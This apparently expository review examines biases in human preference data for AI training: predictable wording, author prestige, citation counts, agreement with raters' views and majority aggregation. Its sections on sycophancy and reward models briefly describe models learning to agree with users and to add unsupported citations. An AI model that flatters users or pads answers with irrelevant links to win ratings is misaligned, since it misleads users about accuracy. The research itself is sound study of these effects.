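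These problems are common in data from open-ended conversations. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from two AI models. It warns that the effect of an answer's style is "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference".

### Is better writing simply more predictable?

Predictability and quality are probably linked to some extent. Language models assign low probability to wrong words, contradictions and sudden changes of subject, which also make a text worse. *When are likely answers right?* (ICML 2026) found that a model's more probable answers are often the more accurate ones, although this depends on the task, the model and the method of choosing tokens. A rater who picks the more predictable of two answers may therefore be picking the one with fewer faults.

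The link does not hold for the most probable text. In 2020 Hugh Zhang and colleagues reported that people's ratings of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. Improbable text was often incoherent, and highly probable text could be repetitive. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in the same year that human writing regularly includes words that a model gives a low probability. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes a related problem with using predictability to measure quality. Simple tricks can produce text that has a good perplexity score but is so plainly incoherent that the researchers left it out of their tests with human raters.

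A straight-line formula like the one Zhang and colleagues fitted can therefore describe only part of the range. HelpSteer answers came from models meant to be useful, so probably few were repetitive enough to fall at the top of the likelihood range. In the middle of the range, answers with higher likelihood may have both fewer mistakes and more familiar phrasing, and the regression cannot separate the two.

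Experts who look for new ideas sometimes favour less predictable text. Zhang and Evans examined 8,005 papers submitted to conferences with public reviews. Papers with less predictable abstracts got slightly higher average ratings, with a correlation of about 0.03. That effect is close to zero for a typical paper, but the less predictable papers divided reviewers more and were clearly more likely to get ratings in the top 5%. Award winners were also less predictable than other papers. In the humanities, however, the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited. The reviewers judged whole papers, while the models scored only the abstracts, so these results are weak evidence about wording. They do show that raters don't always prefer typical text, and that their preference may depend on whether they are supposed to reward novelty.

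Comparisons of human text with AI rewrites come closer to isolating the effect of wording. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked readers to compare scientific texts with a language model's attempts to improve them. Readers favoured the rewrites most strongly for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases and had no clear preference in many others. The prompts often explicitly asked the model to make the text clearer, so a preference for the clearer version does not prove bias. The mixed results also suggest that any general preference for AI-edited prose is modest.

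Processing fluency can explain a preference for predictable text only if such text is easier to read, which is also uncertain. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that AI-written texts were on average 6.5% less surprising per word than matching human texts, yet used rarer words. A rare word can be easy to predict from its context and still take longer to read. Texts that became more predictable tended to show smaller increases in estimated reading time per word, with a correlation of 0.44. So predictability seems to make text easier to read, but it is only one factor.

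### Famous poems against imitations

People often take a well-known poetry study as evidence that ordinary readers like conventional writing. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, tested non-expert readers on poems by ten famous poets, including T. S. Eliot, and on imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. In the first experiment, the readers guessed whether each poem came from a person or a machine. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, slightly worse than chance. According to Nature Asia's summary, the five poems they were least likely to attribute to a person were all by real poets.

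In the second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that the poems were by people, told another that they were by AI, and told a third nothing. Readers who were told that a poem was by AI gave it lower ratings on 13 qualities, regardless of who wrote it. Readers who were told nothing rated the AI poems higher on average than the human poems.

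Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine-made incoherence. This fits the idea that people like what they can process easily. But simplicity is an advantage for someone who wants to enjoy a poem without studying it, so the preference may not be a bias. Rhyme, which is easy to recognise, may also have raised the ratings of ChatGPT's poems, according to an essay in Literary Hub. In the title of his 2024 discussion of the study, the computer scientist Ernest Davis calls ChatGPT's poetry "incompetent and banal". If he is right, untrained readers preferred worse poems, but that judgment depends on whether experts or ordinary readers should decide what makes a poem good.

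Simplicity also differs from typicality as measured by how well a language model predicts a text. A model trained on many copies of a famous poem may predict its words well, even if the poem puzzles most human readers. By that measure, a poem by Emily Dickinson could count as more typical than an imitation of her. The experiment is therefore evidence that lay readers prefer accessible writing, but it supports the HelpSteer result only indirectly.

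### A failed attempt to hold quality fixed

The next step is to write pairs of texts that are equally good but differ in predictability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports an attempt to do this with short stories by Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model. The two researchers planned to show the pairs to AI judges, but first they checked whether the stories were good enough by scoring each from 1 to 5 without knowing which version it was.

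They tried three ways of getting less predictable stories:

- They asked the model for a story that it would give a probability below 10%. The results were no less predictable than usual. The researchers suspect that the model turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which a base model may well expect.
- They raised the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more common. This made the stories much less predictable but damaged some of them. In one, a map shows a river, and the next line says the river has not existed for centuries.
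- They generated ordinary stories and picked out pairs that happened to differ in predictability. The differences were smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories they checked scored only 1 and 2.

The researchers read eight pairs of stories and preferred the more predictable one in six. Chance alone would produce six or more out of eight about 14% of the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence of a preference. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, which gave the researchers a good reason to reject them. But the two groups had nearly the same median score, and one of the less predictable stories scored 4.5 and won its comparison. Unusual writing can be good, but this small model did not produce good examples reliably. The pairs failed the quality check, so the researchers did not show them to any AI judge.

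The failure also suggests another interpretation of the HelpSteer result. Unusual answers from a model of modest ability often contain mistakes, so raters who see many of them have good reason to be suspicious of unusual text. The data cannot show whether they would be as suspicious of unusual text from a skilled writer.

### An experiment that could settle the question

In a better test, skilled editors would take good answers and write two versions of each, with the same facts in the same order and at the same length. One version would use common phrases and the other less common but natural ones. Researchers would use several base models to check that the versions differed in typicality. Raters would then choose between the two versions, with their order on the screen randomized.

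The hardest part is establishing that the two versions are equally good. Researchers could ask other people to rate their quality, but those people may also like typical wording, so matching the versions on these ratings could remove the bias that the experiment is meant to find. It would be safer to test whether readers can follow each version's instructions and answer questions about the text afterwards, and to time them. If readers do equally well with both versions in the same time and raters still choose the typical one 57% of the time, the preference looks like bias. If readers understand the typical version more quickly, at least part of the preference is for a real benefit.

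A second experiment could keep the answers the same and vary what raters read beforehand. Half of them would first do an unrelated task in which the less common phrases appeared many times, and the other half would do the same task without those phrases. Both groups would then compare the same pairs of answers, so a difference in quality could not explain a difference in their choices. This would test familiarity itself, but only familiarity gained in an hour or so, not the kind that builds up over years of reading.

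Both experiments would need far more than eight pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference, researchers need about 780 independent comparisons, and more if the same raters or prompts appear repeatedly. They should also publish each rater's choices separately, because an average near 50% could combine one group that likes stock phrases with another, perhaps the full-time raters, that is tired of them. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares judgments of AI-written stories, warns that when raters agree little more than they would by chance, a majority vote may depend on who took part.

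## Do famous names and mainstream sources raise ratings?

The effect of a name is easier to test than the effect of wording, because an experimenter can change the name on a text and leave the rest unchanged. The best experiments of this kind come from academic peer review, in which researchers advise a journal or conference whether to publish a manuscript. Reviewers are specialists who judge one long text, usually over weeks, while a rater may spend a minute or two on a pair of AI answers. If a famous name sways people who read that closely, it could plausibly sway raters too.

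### One manuscript, two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 Google Scholar citations, while Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation gave neither an advantage. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name on it, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

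Naming an author in the invitation changes who agrees to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The main comparison therefore uses only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
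| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

We can approximate a pairwise choice by comparing a random report on Smith's version with a random report on Inoua's. The report on Smith's is more favourable 67% of the time, equally favourable 23% and less favourable 10%. Splitting the ties evenly gives Smith a win rate of 78%, compared with about 57% for the more typical answer in the matched HelpSteer pairs. However, a Nobel laureate and a novice are about as far apart in fame as two researchers can be, while many HelpSteer answers differed only a little in typicality. Each reviewer also saw just one version, so nobody chose between the two names.

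Compared with showing no name, showing Inoua's name raised the share of rejections by 17 percentage points, while showing Smith's lowered it by 26. An obscure name in an AI answer might likewise lower the answer's rating, rather than just fail to raise it.

Reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, such as whether its conclusions followed from the data. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, even on whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could judge by looking at them. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good first impression raises ratings of everything else. Reviewers were probably not trying to flatter Smith, because Smith would never learn who had written the reports. Smith's name swayed reviewers with many citations about as much as those with few.

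The experiment used one paper in one field, and the two names differ in more than fame. They may suggest different national origins, and reviewers who recognised Smith may have admired his earlier work. Self-selection can also soften the effect. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua judged the paper less harshly than those who first saw his name on the manuscript. Raters whose employer assigns their pairs do not self-select in this way.

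### Famous authors at a conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, studied 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups. One group saw the authors' names and institutions (single-blind review), and the other did not (double-blind review). Most papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers counted an author as famous if that person had at least three papers at earlier meetings of the conference and at least 100 in a standard computer science bibliography. Eighty-one papers had a famous author.

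Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the double-blind scores, then tested whether the other reviewers favoured some papers more than that estimate predicted. Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63, which would raise a 30% chance to 41%. The multiplier was 1.58 for authors at top universities and 2.10 for those at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. The confidence interval for famous authors runs from 1.05 to 2.5, so the effect could be slight or large.

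Nobody changed any names in this experiment, and famous authors may have written better papers. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) explains how that could look like bias. Two double-blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38, so their average score is a noisy measure of quality. If famous authors do write better papers, fame predicts some of the quality that the score doesn't capture. The regression would then show an effect of fame even if reviewers ignored the names.

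Stelmakh and colleagues ran the same statistical test on simulated reviewers who had no bias. The test should have produced false positives in no more than 5% of runs, but under plausible conditions it did so in at least half. In one set of simulations, this happened even though the simulated double-blind reviewers agreed with each other much more than the real ones had. Another difficulty is that the real reviewers had first asked for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names asked more often for papers from top institutions. Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that the bias was absent. The matched HelpSteer test has a similar weakness, because its correctness scores are also a noisy measure of quality. Huber and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every reviewer the same text.

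### The resubmitted articles

The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published an experiment on prestige in 1982. With the authors' permission, they took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American departments and gave them invented authors and institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". They resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The other nine went through full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in method.

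Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so nobody knows how many would have been rejected anyway. The journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each of the nine articles had that chance of rejection regardless of author, at least eight would be rejected 44% of the time. Articles that had already passed review once should have done better than average, but only if reviewers judge consistently.

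There is evidence that reviewers often disagree about the same manuscript. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in the preprint *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, cite a study in which reviewers agreed no more than chance would predict. They also describe an experiment at a large machine-learning conference suggesting that a second round of review would accept only 38 to 64% of the same papers. The eight rejections may therefore reflect unreliable reviewing as much as the loss of a prestigious name. Other critics objected to the deception of editors and reviewers.

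In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) drew on a review of research on journals to propose a mocking "author's formula". Under this formula, authors who want to be published should avoid challenging existing beliefs, obtaining surprising results and writing clearly. If he was right about the first two rules, reviewers favour familiar conclusions and will still do so when a famous name is removed from a paper.

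Later experiments gave mixed results on how much prestige matters. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Okike and others sent reviewers an invented study under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable than those who did not. In an earlier trial, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Showing the names made no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions but helped those in the middle, which a simple preference for prestige would not explain.

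Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence that status affected the ratings. A university's name may be a weaker signal than a Nobel laureate's. *The present and future of peer review* describes reviewers' biases as highly sensitive to context, so the large effect in Huber's experiment is a poor guide to the size of any effect in the ratings used to train AI models.

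### Citations in AI answers

People trust an AI answer more when it includes reference links, even if the links are broken or invented. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI had given to nine search questions, on topics from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some saw the answers without links, and others saw them with links that were valid in some cases and broken or invented in others. All participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones.

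In another part of the experiment, Li and Aral displayed the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. They drew this number at random, so it contained no information about the answer, but percentages between 65 and 95 raised trust and percentages between 5 and 35 lowered it. These effects are causal because participants were randomly assigned. However, participants rated answers one at a time, and the experiment varied whether an answer had links, not how famous the cited sources were.

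In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes from their website, where a user asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous AI models that can search the web, and chooses one. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. The site had 11,650 users in 136 countries. The voters judged answers to their own questions, whereas hired raters usually judge answers to someone else's.

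Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds(A chosen over B) = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (feature of A − feature of B)

They normalised the differences, so one unit does not correspond to one extra link or word. Applying the logistic function to β gives the win rate for an answer with a one-unit lead when the two models are equally strong.

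| Feature of the answer | β | Win rate with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Cites technology sites, such as Stack Overflow | 0.073 | 52% |
| Cites community sites and blogs, such as Substack | 0.061 | 52% |
| Cites social media, such as TikTok | 0.057 | 51% |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

The coefficients for source types are adjusted for the number of citations in an answer, and they are small compared with the coefficient for that number. The number of citations had its largest effect when users asked for analysis and no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help fixing a program.

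For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with higher ratings almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with ratings. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, and answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been better in other ways, such as by covering more points. Li and Aral's experiment makes a causal explanation more likely, because it found that invalid links raised trust even when the text was the same.

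### Did voters favour mainstream sources?

Voters showed little sign of preferring established newspapers or encyclopedias. Arena, which hosts the website, analysed the first 7,000 or so votes separately. Answers that cited YouTube or community sites such as Reddit did better, while citing news, government or university sites, academic journals or Wikipedia had no significant effect. When the analysis also accounted for answer length and the number of citations, no type of source had a significant effect. In the larger dataset, citing technology sites, community sites or social media clearly helped an answer, and citing Wikipedia hurt it.

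This is weaker evidence about prominence, because YouTube and Reddit are among the world's best-known websites. In a later summary, Arena attributes the pattern to a preference for "recognizable domains", but almost every voter would recognise Wikipedia too. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that voters disliked them because its articles are often long and general, and poorly suited to questions about current events. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. That voter seems to have wanted more recent information, which is a matter of quality.

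The categories are also too broad to measure a source's standing. "US news" includes *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* but also BuzzFeed and Breitbart, and a blog by a leading economist falls into the same group as an anonymous forum post. Different companies' models also cite different sources. In Arena's first analysis, just over half of the citations in OpenAI models' answers were to news sites, and those models ranked lowest. The regression adjusts for each model's overall strength, but its estimate of the effect of citing news is less reliable when one company's models supply so many of the news citations.

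### Off the beaten path

The result closest to the choice between two restaurants comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026). They looked for features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets, without choosing the features in advance. They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Then they trained a small neural network to break the difference between two answers' embeddings into 32 features, and used a language model to describe each feature in words. Finally, they tested how well each feature predicted which answer people chose.

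In one dataset, Community Alignment, the method found a feature described as "recommends off-the-beaten-path options" in 13% of the data. At equal length, answers that leaned towards such options had a win rate 7 points lower than answers that leaned away from them (roughly 46.5% against 53.5%).

This result could reflect a preference for well-known places, but it could also reflect sensible caution, since a place off the beaten path may be harder to reach or offer less to do. The feature also describes a kind of advice, and nobody measured how famous the recommended places were. Another feature in the same dataset, an emphasis on sustainable and eco-friendly options, was associated with a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues estimated the features separately, so if advice about little-known places often mentioned sustainability, that may explain part of the 7-point difference.

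None of these studies varied the fame of a restaurant, person or product while keeping the rest of the answer the same. The evidence that famous names raise the ratings of AI answers is therefore indirect and comes from studies of peer review and from correlations such as this one.

### Swapping the names in AI answers

*The Silent Judge* (2025) has already tried this kind of swap on AI judges, keeping pairs of answers fixed and exchanging the labels that said where each came from. On one set of everyday questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 7% towards whichever answer was labelled "human" over the one labelled "unknown". The label "expert" had a stronger effect.

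Researchers could run a similar test on human raters by writing two restaurant recommendations, X and Y. Half the raters would see the famous name in X and the obscure one in Y, and the other half would see the reverse. Suppose X is the better text, and the famous restaurant wins 68% of the time in X but 42% in Y. The average is 55%, five points above the 50% expected if the names had no effect. Averaging cancels out the difference between the texts, so X and Y need not be equally good.

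Both descriptions must be true of both restaurants. Otherwise a rater who knows the famous one may notice that it doesn't serve the dish described, and give the answer that names it a lower rating for that reason. Researchers could choose restaurants with the same cuisine and prices, and mention only what they have in common.

Some raters should also see proof that the restaurants are equally good, such as identical scores from a blind tasting. If the famous name wins 60% of the time without this proof and 54% with it, about six of the ten points above an even split came from raters reasonably inferring quality from fame, and the other four came from bias. To test mainstream sources, researchers could show some raters a claim attributed to a national newspaper and others the same claim attributed to a neighbourhood blog.

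After the choice, each rater would say which of the names he or she already knew. A few invented names on the list would reveal people who claim to know everything. The researchers could then separate familiarity from prominence:

log-odds(A chosen over B) = T + a × (F_A − F_B) + b × (P_A − P_B)

T is the effect of the texts, F is how well the rater knows each restaurant, and P is the restaurant's prominence, for instance the logarithm of its number of reviews. If a is above zero, raters favour restaurants they know personally. If b is above zero, they favour the more famous restaurant even when they know both equally well. Because fame and familiarity usually go together, separating their effects would require raters from several cities, who know different obscure restaurants.

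### Deference, liking and reputation

A rater may choose an answer that cites a famous newspaper out of deference, because the newspaper is probably right. Or the rater may like the answer better because the name is familiar, as in the mere-exposure experiments, without thinking it is more accurate. Letting raters check the claim should help distinguish the two, since a rater who has confirmed it no longer needs to defer but may still like the familiar name. Deference should also depend on the subject, so a medical journal's name should raise ratings more for a claim about drugs than for one about restaurants.

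Huber's experiment does not clearly show whether reviewers deferred to Smith's reputation or whether their good opinion of Smith changed how the paper looked to them. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers assumed a prominent researcher's paper was better, which sounds like deference. But the reviewers had the full manuscript, and they rated even its figures and tables higher under Smith's name, though they could have judged these for themselves.

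Some would reply that using reputation is reasonable. Tomkins and colleagues say that whether to discourage reviewers from using an institution's quality to judge a paper's interest is a question of ethics and policy. Like the recognition heuristic, reputation can be a good guide when someone knows little else. Smith did co-write the paper, so reviewers who saw his name had true and relevant information. Since reviewers often disagree about quality, each has some reason to doubt their own reading and give weight to an author's record.

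How much weight a rater should give a source's name depends on what else the rater knows. Suppose that claims in a famous newspaper are right 80% of the time and claims on an obscure blog 50%. Before checking anything, a rater should consider a claim 30 percentage points more likely to be true if it comes from the newspaper. If the rater then finds evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, the probabilities become 94% and 80% by Bayes' rule, and the gap shrinks to 14 points. If the evidence is 50 times as likely, they become 99.5% and 98%, so the newspaper's name should make little difference.

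Trusting an answer because it has reference links is reasonable if most links support the claims next to them, but a user who rarely clicks has no good way of knowing whether they do. If reward models learn to score answers higher for having links, whether or not the links support anything, training encourages the assistant to add more of them, and links become a less reliable sign of accuracy.

Even when each rater uses reputation sensibly, pooling their choices can give it too much weight. If 100 raters choose a famous restaurant because they have all heard it is good, the preference data contain 100 choices but only one piece of information about the food. If raters judged only what they could check, the developer could add reputation separately and count it once.

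## Popular opinions: individual taste and majority counting

Suppose a user asks which part of a city has the best food. Most people would say the old town, and a minority would say the suburbs. An answer that praises the old town can win the most votes for three reasons. Raters may like it because they know most people hold that view. They may rate it higher because they hold the view themselves, even when another answer is better argued. Or the raters may all be unbiased and report their honest tastes, in which case the old town wins because more of them prefer it.

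Only the first reason is a taste for popularity. Preference data look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, warning raters against conformity would change nothing if most of them simply prefer the old town.

### Sixty raters against forty

If 60 of 100 raters prefer the old town, 40 prefer the suburbs, and each always picks the answer he or she agrees with, the reward model learns to score the majority's answer 0.405 higher, as in the earlier restaurant example. That gap would fit raters who each lean slightly towards the old town. Fitting the 60 would take a much larger gap, and fitting the 40 would take an equally large one in the other direction. The reward model has no information about who is rating, so it uses the same gap for both groups.

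The misfit is easier to see with a third answer that recommends both areas. Suppose the 60 rank the answers old town, both, suburbs, and the 40 rank them in reverse. Every pair of answers then splits 60–40, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.405 in the Bradley-Terry formula. But score gaps add up, so if the old town leads "both" by 0.405 and "both" leads the suburbs by the same amount, the old town must lead the suburbs by 0.81, which predicts a 69–31 split. No set of three scores fits all three pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that a single version of the formula cannot represent a mixture of raters with different preferences, even if the formula describes every individual rater.

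*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects reduce the votes on each pair of answers to the majority's choice before training and treat the rest as noise. If 60 raters prefer one answer and 40 prefer the other, the training data then contains no record of the 40. Even when the data keeps the split, later optimisation can make a model favour the majority's answer by much more than 60–40, which researchers call preference collapse.

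### A voting rule inside the reward model

With only two answers, the larger group's choice wins, but with three or more it may lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of votes it wins, averaged over its contests with the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

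Changing the 40 raters' ranking shows how this differs from majority rule. They still think the old town is overrated, but their first choice is now the answer that recommends both areas, followed by the suburbs and then the old town. The 60 still rank the old town first, both areas second, and the suburbs third.

| Answer | Votes against "old town" | Votes against "both" | Votes against "suburbs" | Borda count |
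|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Suburbs | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the old-town answer to each of the others, yet "both" has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives "both" a score about 0.31 higher than the old-town answer's, so the reward model would predict that 58% of raters prefer "both" to the old-town answer. Only 40% do.

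Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broad acceptability over a narrower majority. They add that critics have long accused it of favouring bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A model can therefore drift towards bland answers even if few raters rank them first.

The result also depends on which answers developers show raters. Without the suburbs answer, the old town beats "both" 60–40. If developers instead keep the suburbs answer and add three paraphrases of the old-town answer, and raters split evenly between the paraphrases, each old-town version has a Borda count of 54%, while "both" falls to 52%. The majority's answer now leads, even though no rater has changed their mind. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in real data.

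Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60 falsely ranked "both" last, its Borda count would drop to 40% and the old town would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A paid rater who sees a few pairs and knows nothing about the other votes has little opportunity to do this, but an organised group of users might be able to.

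The Borda count also largely ignores how much an answer matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for university applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant leaves each of 80 well-off students one point worse off, through annoyance, and each of 20 poorer students ten points better off. The average student gains 1.2 points, but the students would vote 80–20 against including the information.

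Pooled choices rank answers by average benefit in some conditions, such as when people's disagreements are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

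### Do raters like a view because it is common?

In most research on following the crowd, participants see what other people think. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), a study of voting in online communities, cites an experiment in which a single visible up-vote raised an item's final rating. But *Following the herd* (2025), on online shopping, cites one study that found no significant effect of popularity cues and another in which stronger displays of popular support were associated with worse results. In Li and Aral's experiment, which is closer to AI training, made-up percentages of satisfied users changed how much people trusted an answer.

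Rating forms don't usually show other people's votes, so a rater who wanted to side with the majority would have to guess the majority opinion. Researchers can ask raters for that guess. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) studied how people of different political affiliations judge offensive content, using both the participants' own ratings and their predictions of how others would rate it.

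The same method could isolate a taste for common views in preference data. Each rater would state a position on an issue, estimate how many people share it, and choose between two equally good answers. Researchers would then compare raters who hold the same position but disagree about how popular it is. If those who think it is common more often choose the answer that supports it, conformity is a possible cause. The test would be stronger if researchers randomly assigned half the raters to first see a genuine poll in which the view has majority support, and the other half to first see a genuine poll from a country where it doesn't. None of the preference-data audits described below did this, so none shows that raters favour an opinion because it is popular.

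### Agreement with the rater's own view

There is better evidence that people reward answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Together the features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

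However, agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore repeated the analysis on three datasets and separated valid claims from invalid and contested ones. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user. It matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

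| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or personal claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were tied. If ties count as half a win, a 10.6-point gap means that the more agreeable answer won about 55% of the time. In HH-RLHF, much of the advantage could come from raters correctly preferring answers that confirmed true claims. This doesn't explain the advantage in Chatbot Arena, which was largest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they are rewarding agreement with themselves. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were in a weaker version of the same situation, because they chose as if they had written the requests.

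A preference for agreement differs from a preference for popular opinions, because people with unusual opinions also want to hear that they are right. A preference for agreement can still favour popular opinions indirectly. If a prompt reveals the user's opinion, a reward model can learn to score responses by whether they agree with it. A neutral prompt gives no such clue, and when raters each vote for their own view, the view that more of them hold gets more votes.

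To measure how much people prefer their own side, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on divisive political issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants then rated one AI answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

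On average, participants' approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side, and approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides. People therefore seem to want agreement less than one might expect, at least when they judge one answer at a time. A small difference in approval could matter more in a forced choice between two answers, because an answer that everyone on its side likes slightly better wins all their votes.

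### The majority among raters

The majority in the preference data may not be the majority among the public. Developers choose whom to hire and what instructions to give, and different raters produce different majorities. Movva and colleagues found many conflicting preferences across their seven datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points in Arena, whereas HH-RLHF raters preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests.

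Many conversations in the PRISM dataset concern contested subjects such as abortion and religion. In this dataset, asserting a definite opinion lowered an answer's win rate by 8 points, declining to give any opinion lowered it by 14, and a neutral, non-partisan tone raised it by 9. These raters seem to have wanted engagement and balance more than a statement of the popular view.

Community Alignment contains a clear case of majority counting. Its raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A reward model that ignores who is asking will favour lists for everyone, even if no rater is biased or cares which format is more common.

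An apparent opinion can also have another explanation. The same raters strongly disliked answers that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even when it is relevant.

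In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested how well language models matched the political opinions of 60 groups of Americans, before and after RLHF. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used the same public survey questions to test seven reward models directly. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with each group's answers. Some models matched people much more closely than others, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education, while groups with more extreme political ideologies were matched less closely.

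That order does not prove that the original raters came from the best-matched groups or shared their views. A reward model that gives similar scores to every survey answer will match a divided group better than a united one, whatever it has learned about politics. The order is also weak evidence of popularity, because a group's opinions can be close to a model's without being common in the country.

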